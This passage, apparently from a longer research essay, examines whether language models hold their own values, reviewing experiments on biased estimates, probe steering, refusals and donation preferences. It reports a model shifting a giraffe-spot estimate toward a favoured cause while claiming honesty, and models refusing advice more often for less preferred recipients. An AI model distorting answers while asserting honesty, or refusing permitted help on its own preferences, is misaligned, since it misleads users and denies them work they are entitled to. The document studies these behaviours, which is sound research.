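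*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which models appear to give up accuracy. A user asks for the most accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The researchers then swapped the sides and kept the threshold the same, so the threshold number itself can't explain a difference in the estimates. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 54 million, then 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million, while repeatedly claiming to give its honest best estimate.

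The shift in the estimates looks more like a value than a forced choice does, because the model acts against its instructions and nobody asked what it preferred. But the model may be trying to please the user. In another example, a Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the donation to go to the good cause. The shift also can't confirm the moral value, because Betley and colleagues infer that value from the shift itself.

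Their experiment with leisure activities avoids that circularity because they measured the preferences separately. They first asked models which activities they preferred. Then, in new conversations, they asked the models to break a tie for a user by choosing at random between two activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock to randomise with.

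The results on effort and accuracy are more compatible than they first seem. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four sets of prizes, even the low-ranked prizes saved lives, and the models didn't work harder for one good prize than for another. Their work got worse when the prize was harmful, and the giraffe estimates moved when a good cause competed with a bad one. The models may have a broad aversion to harm that affects what they do, while their detailed rankings of good outcomes barely affect the quality of their work. That aversion could be a value, or a habit from training to refuse harmful requests.

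### Does the internal state drive the choice?

Mazeika and colleagues used a probe to read a model's ranking from its activations. Let h be the list of activations when the model reads about an outcome, and w the weights that the probe has learned. The probe's score is

s = w · h

This score can predict choices without helping to cause them. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives the example of a model that prefers maths problems. A probe might predict its choices by detecting that a task is a maths problem, without detecting how the model evaluates the task. The post proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. A probe that detects maths should then stop predicting the model's choices, while one that detects the model's evaluation should still predict them.

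Even a probe that follows the change only reads. To find out whether the model uses the state, a researcher has to alter it, as researchers can with Othello-GPT's board. She can add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

h′ = h + αw, which gives s′ = s + α(w · w)

For example, if w is (2, 1) and the activations h are (1, 3), the score is 5. With α = 0.4, the activations become (1.8, 3.4) and the score rises to 7. The arithmetic guarantees this rise, so the experiment tests whether raising the parrot's score makes the model choose the parrot over the library. The researcher should also test random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might alter the answer.

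If the change along w is the only one that shifts the choices, the state helps cause them, as representationalists require. If the choices stay the same, the probe may have found a by-product, although the model could store the same information elsewhere.

A model that only predicts what people favour would pass this test too, because raising its estimate of the parrot's popularity would make it choose the parrot. The researcher should therefore also ask the altered model which outcome most people would choose. The alteration should change both answers if the model only predicts, but it might change only the first if the model has its own preference. However, people often assume that others share their tastes, and a model with real preferences might do the same, so both of its answers could change as well.

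### Does the ranking carry over to other work?

A value should guide choices across situations, so a ranking from forced choices should also predict behaviour in very different tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies typically estimate preferences within one task, or elicit them without testing whether they explain behaviour in strategically different settings.

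*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then used separate conversations to test how far those preferences carried over to three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlation with the model's preferences of 0.94 to 0.98 |
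| Refusing to give that advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions correctly to win money for a recipient | Slightly more accurate for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear effect in two |
| Completing research and hacking tasks to win money for a recipient | No significant effect in any model |

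The first result is the least informative because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and a model with information about which organisations people respect will answer both the same way. The refusals are more interesting because the researchers didn't ask the models to treat recipients differently. But controversy about an organisation might separately cause both its low ranking and the refusals.

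The effect on accuracy was tiny. One model answered 88.9 per cent of the questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. The research and hacking tasks were closest to real work, but Slama and colleagues warn that those tests had too few trials to detect small effects. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh other preferences, or that the rankings may reflect learned associations that have little effect on behaviour.

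Wang and colleagues had each model begin the professional task it chose, but they stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money. Answers that short can show which task a model picks, but not whether it works better on the tasks it prefers.

In a stricter test, a model would manage something for a long time, such as a simulated town with a limited budget, and the researcher would record its spending. Before the test, the researcher would use the model's forced choices to predict that spending and write the predictions down. The researcher would also check how well an average human ranking predicts the spending. If the human ranking does just as well, the experiment hasn't found anything specific to this model.

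### Whose preferences is the model reporting?

A more direct control is to ask the model which outcome it would prefer and, in a separate conversation, which of the same outcomes most people would prefer. In a related check, Slama and colleagues asked models to rank the recipients alphabetically. The models did so almost perfectly, and the order was unrelated to their preferences. This shows that the models can rank the same items by different standards on request. Popularity is harder to separate from preference, because a model with values could easily share most people's values.

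A researcher can test whether a model has its own preferences or reports other people's by using pairs of options on which its stated preference differs from its prediction of what people want. Suppose a model gives both answers for 1,000 pairs and they agree on 930. Those 930 can't separate the two explanations, but on the other 70 the researcher can see which answer the model acts on when choosing means giving something up. If it acts on its stated preference in 60 of the 70, its answers are more than a report of what it thinks people want. If it acts on its prediction in 60, "I would prefer" was probably a poor description of what guides it.

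The control needs other versions too, because the model might be predicting someone other than the average person. The researcher could ask the model what an AI in a science-fiction story would choose, or what the company that made the model would want. She should also compare the model's predictions with real surveys, since a model that predicts people badly might seem to disagree with them.

Another approach is to change what the model knows about people while keeping the options the same. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Qwen this way, telling them about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which have the same value but which people treat differently. In one version, the information was useless. For example, the models learned that people prefer 28 Tanas to 26 Tenits, which is unsurprising because 28 is more than 26. A model that weighs evidence about people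 should ignore this. If a model instead started to favour Tanas, it would be copying the form of the sentence, which is a third way to give consistent answers without caring about the outcomes.

If a model's preferences always match its predictions of what people prefer, it may still have values, because a person with entirely conventional tastes also has values. The match would only mean that the model's forced choices are not evidence for or against its having values.

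### A model that passes some tests and fails others

A hypothetical model says it ranks clean water above libraries and honesty above flattery. Its forced choices always match these rankings, whatever the order or wording of the options. A researcher then runs the other tests.

| Test | Clean water above libraries | Honesty above flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Words and choices | Match in written dilemmas | Match in written dilemmas |
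| Cost | Essays are no better when the prize is a well instead of a library | It criticises a bad manuscript even when flattery would earn it a higher rating |
| Cause | Weakening the internal state changes its choices and its predictions about people | Weakening the state makes it flatter, but its predictions about people stay the same |
| Transfer | Its spending in simulated towns doesn't follow the ranking | In long editing jobs, it points out errors that the writer hoped to hide |
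| Own choice or prediction | Its choices match its predictions about people | It predicts that most people want flattery, and doesn't flatter |

The obvious conclusion is that the model knows people rank clean water above libraries but cares little about that ranking, and that it does care about honesty. A single coherence score would have hidden this difference.

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much each result should matter. Suppose that, after the forced choices, the researcher is 56 per cent confident that the model has each value. She thinks the essays would show no effect in 40 per cent of models that valued clean water and 95 per cent of models that didn't, so finding no effect lowers her confidence in that value to 35 per cent. If the town's spending would not follow the ranking in 20 per cent of models with the value and 80 per cent of models without it, finding that mismatch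 lowers her confidence to 12 per cent. For honesty, suppose that 60 per cent of models with the value would criticise the manuscript even if that meant a lower rating, and only 10 per cent of models without it would. If the model does criticise it, her confidence that the model values honesty rises from 56 to 88 per cent.

These calculations treat the results as independent evidence, which they may not be. If developers specifically trained the model never to flatter writers, that habit alone could explain the results from both the manuscript and the editing jobs. The researcher should therefore test for honesty in a setting that training probably didn't cover, for example by checking whether the model admits a mistake in its own work that nobody would otherwise find.

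An interpretationist, a dispositionalist or a representationalist would have good reason to conclude from the honesty results that the model wants to be honest. A defender of the hedonic theory wouldn't, because none of the tests in the table measures feeling.

The conclusion about clean water could also change. The model may have spent little on pipes because it assumed that the national government pays for them. If its spending followed the ranking once the researcher told it that the town was responsible, the earlier failure would have reflected that assumption, and the 12 per cent figure would be too low.
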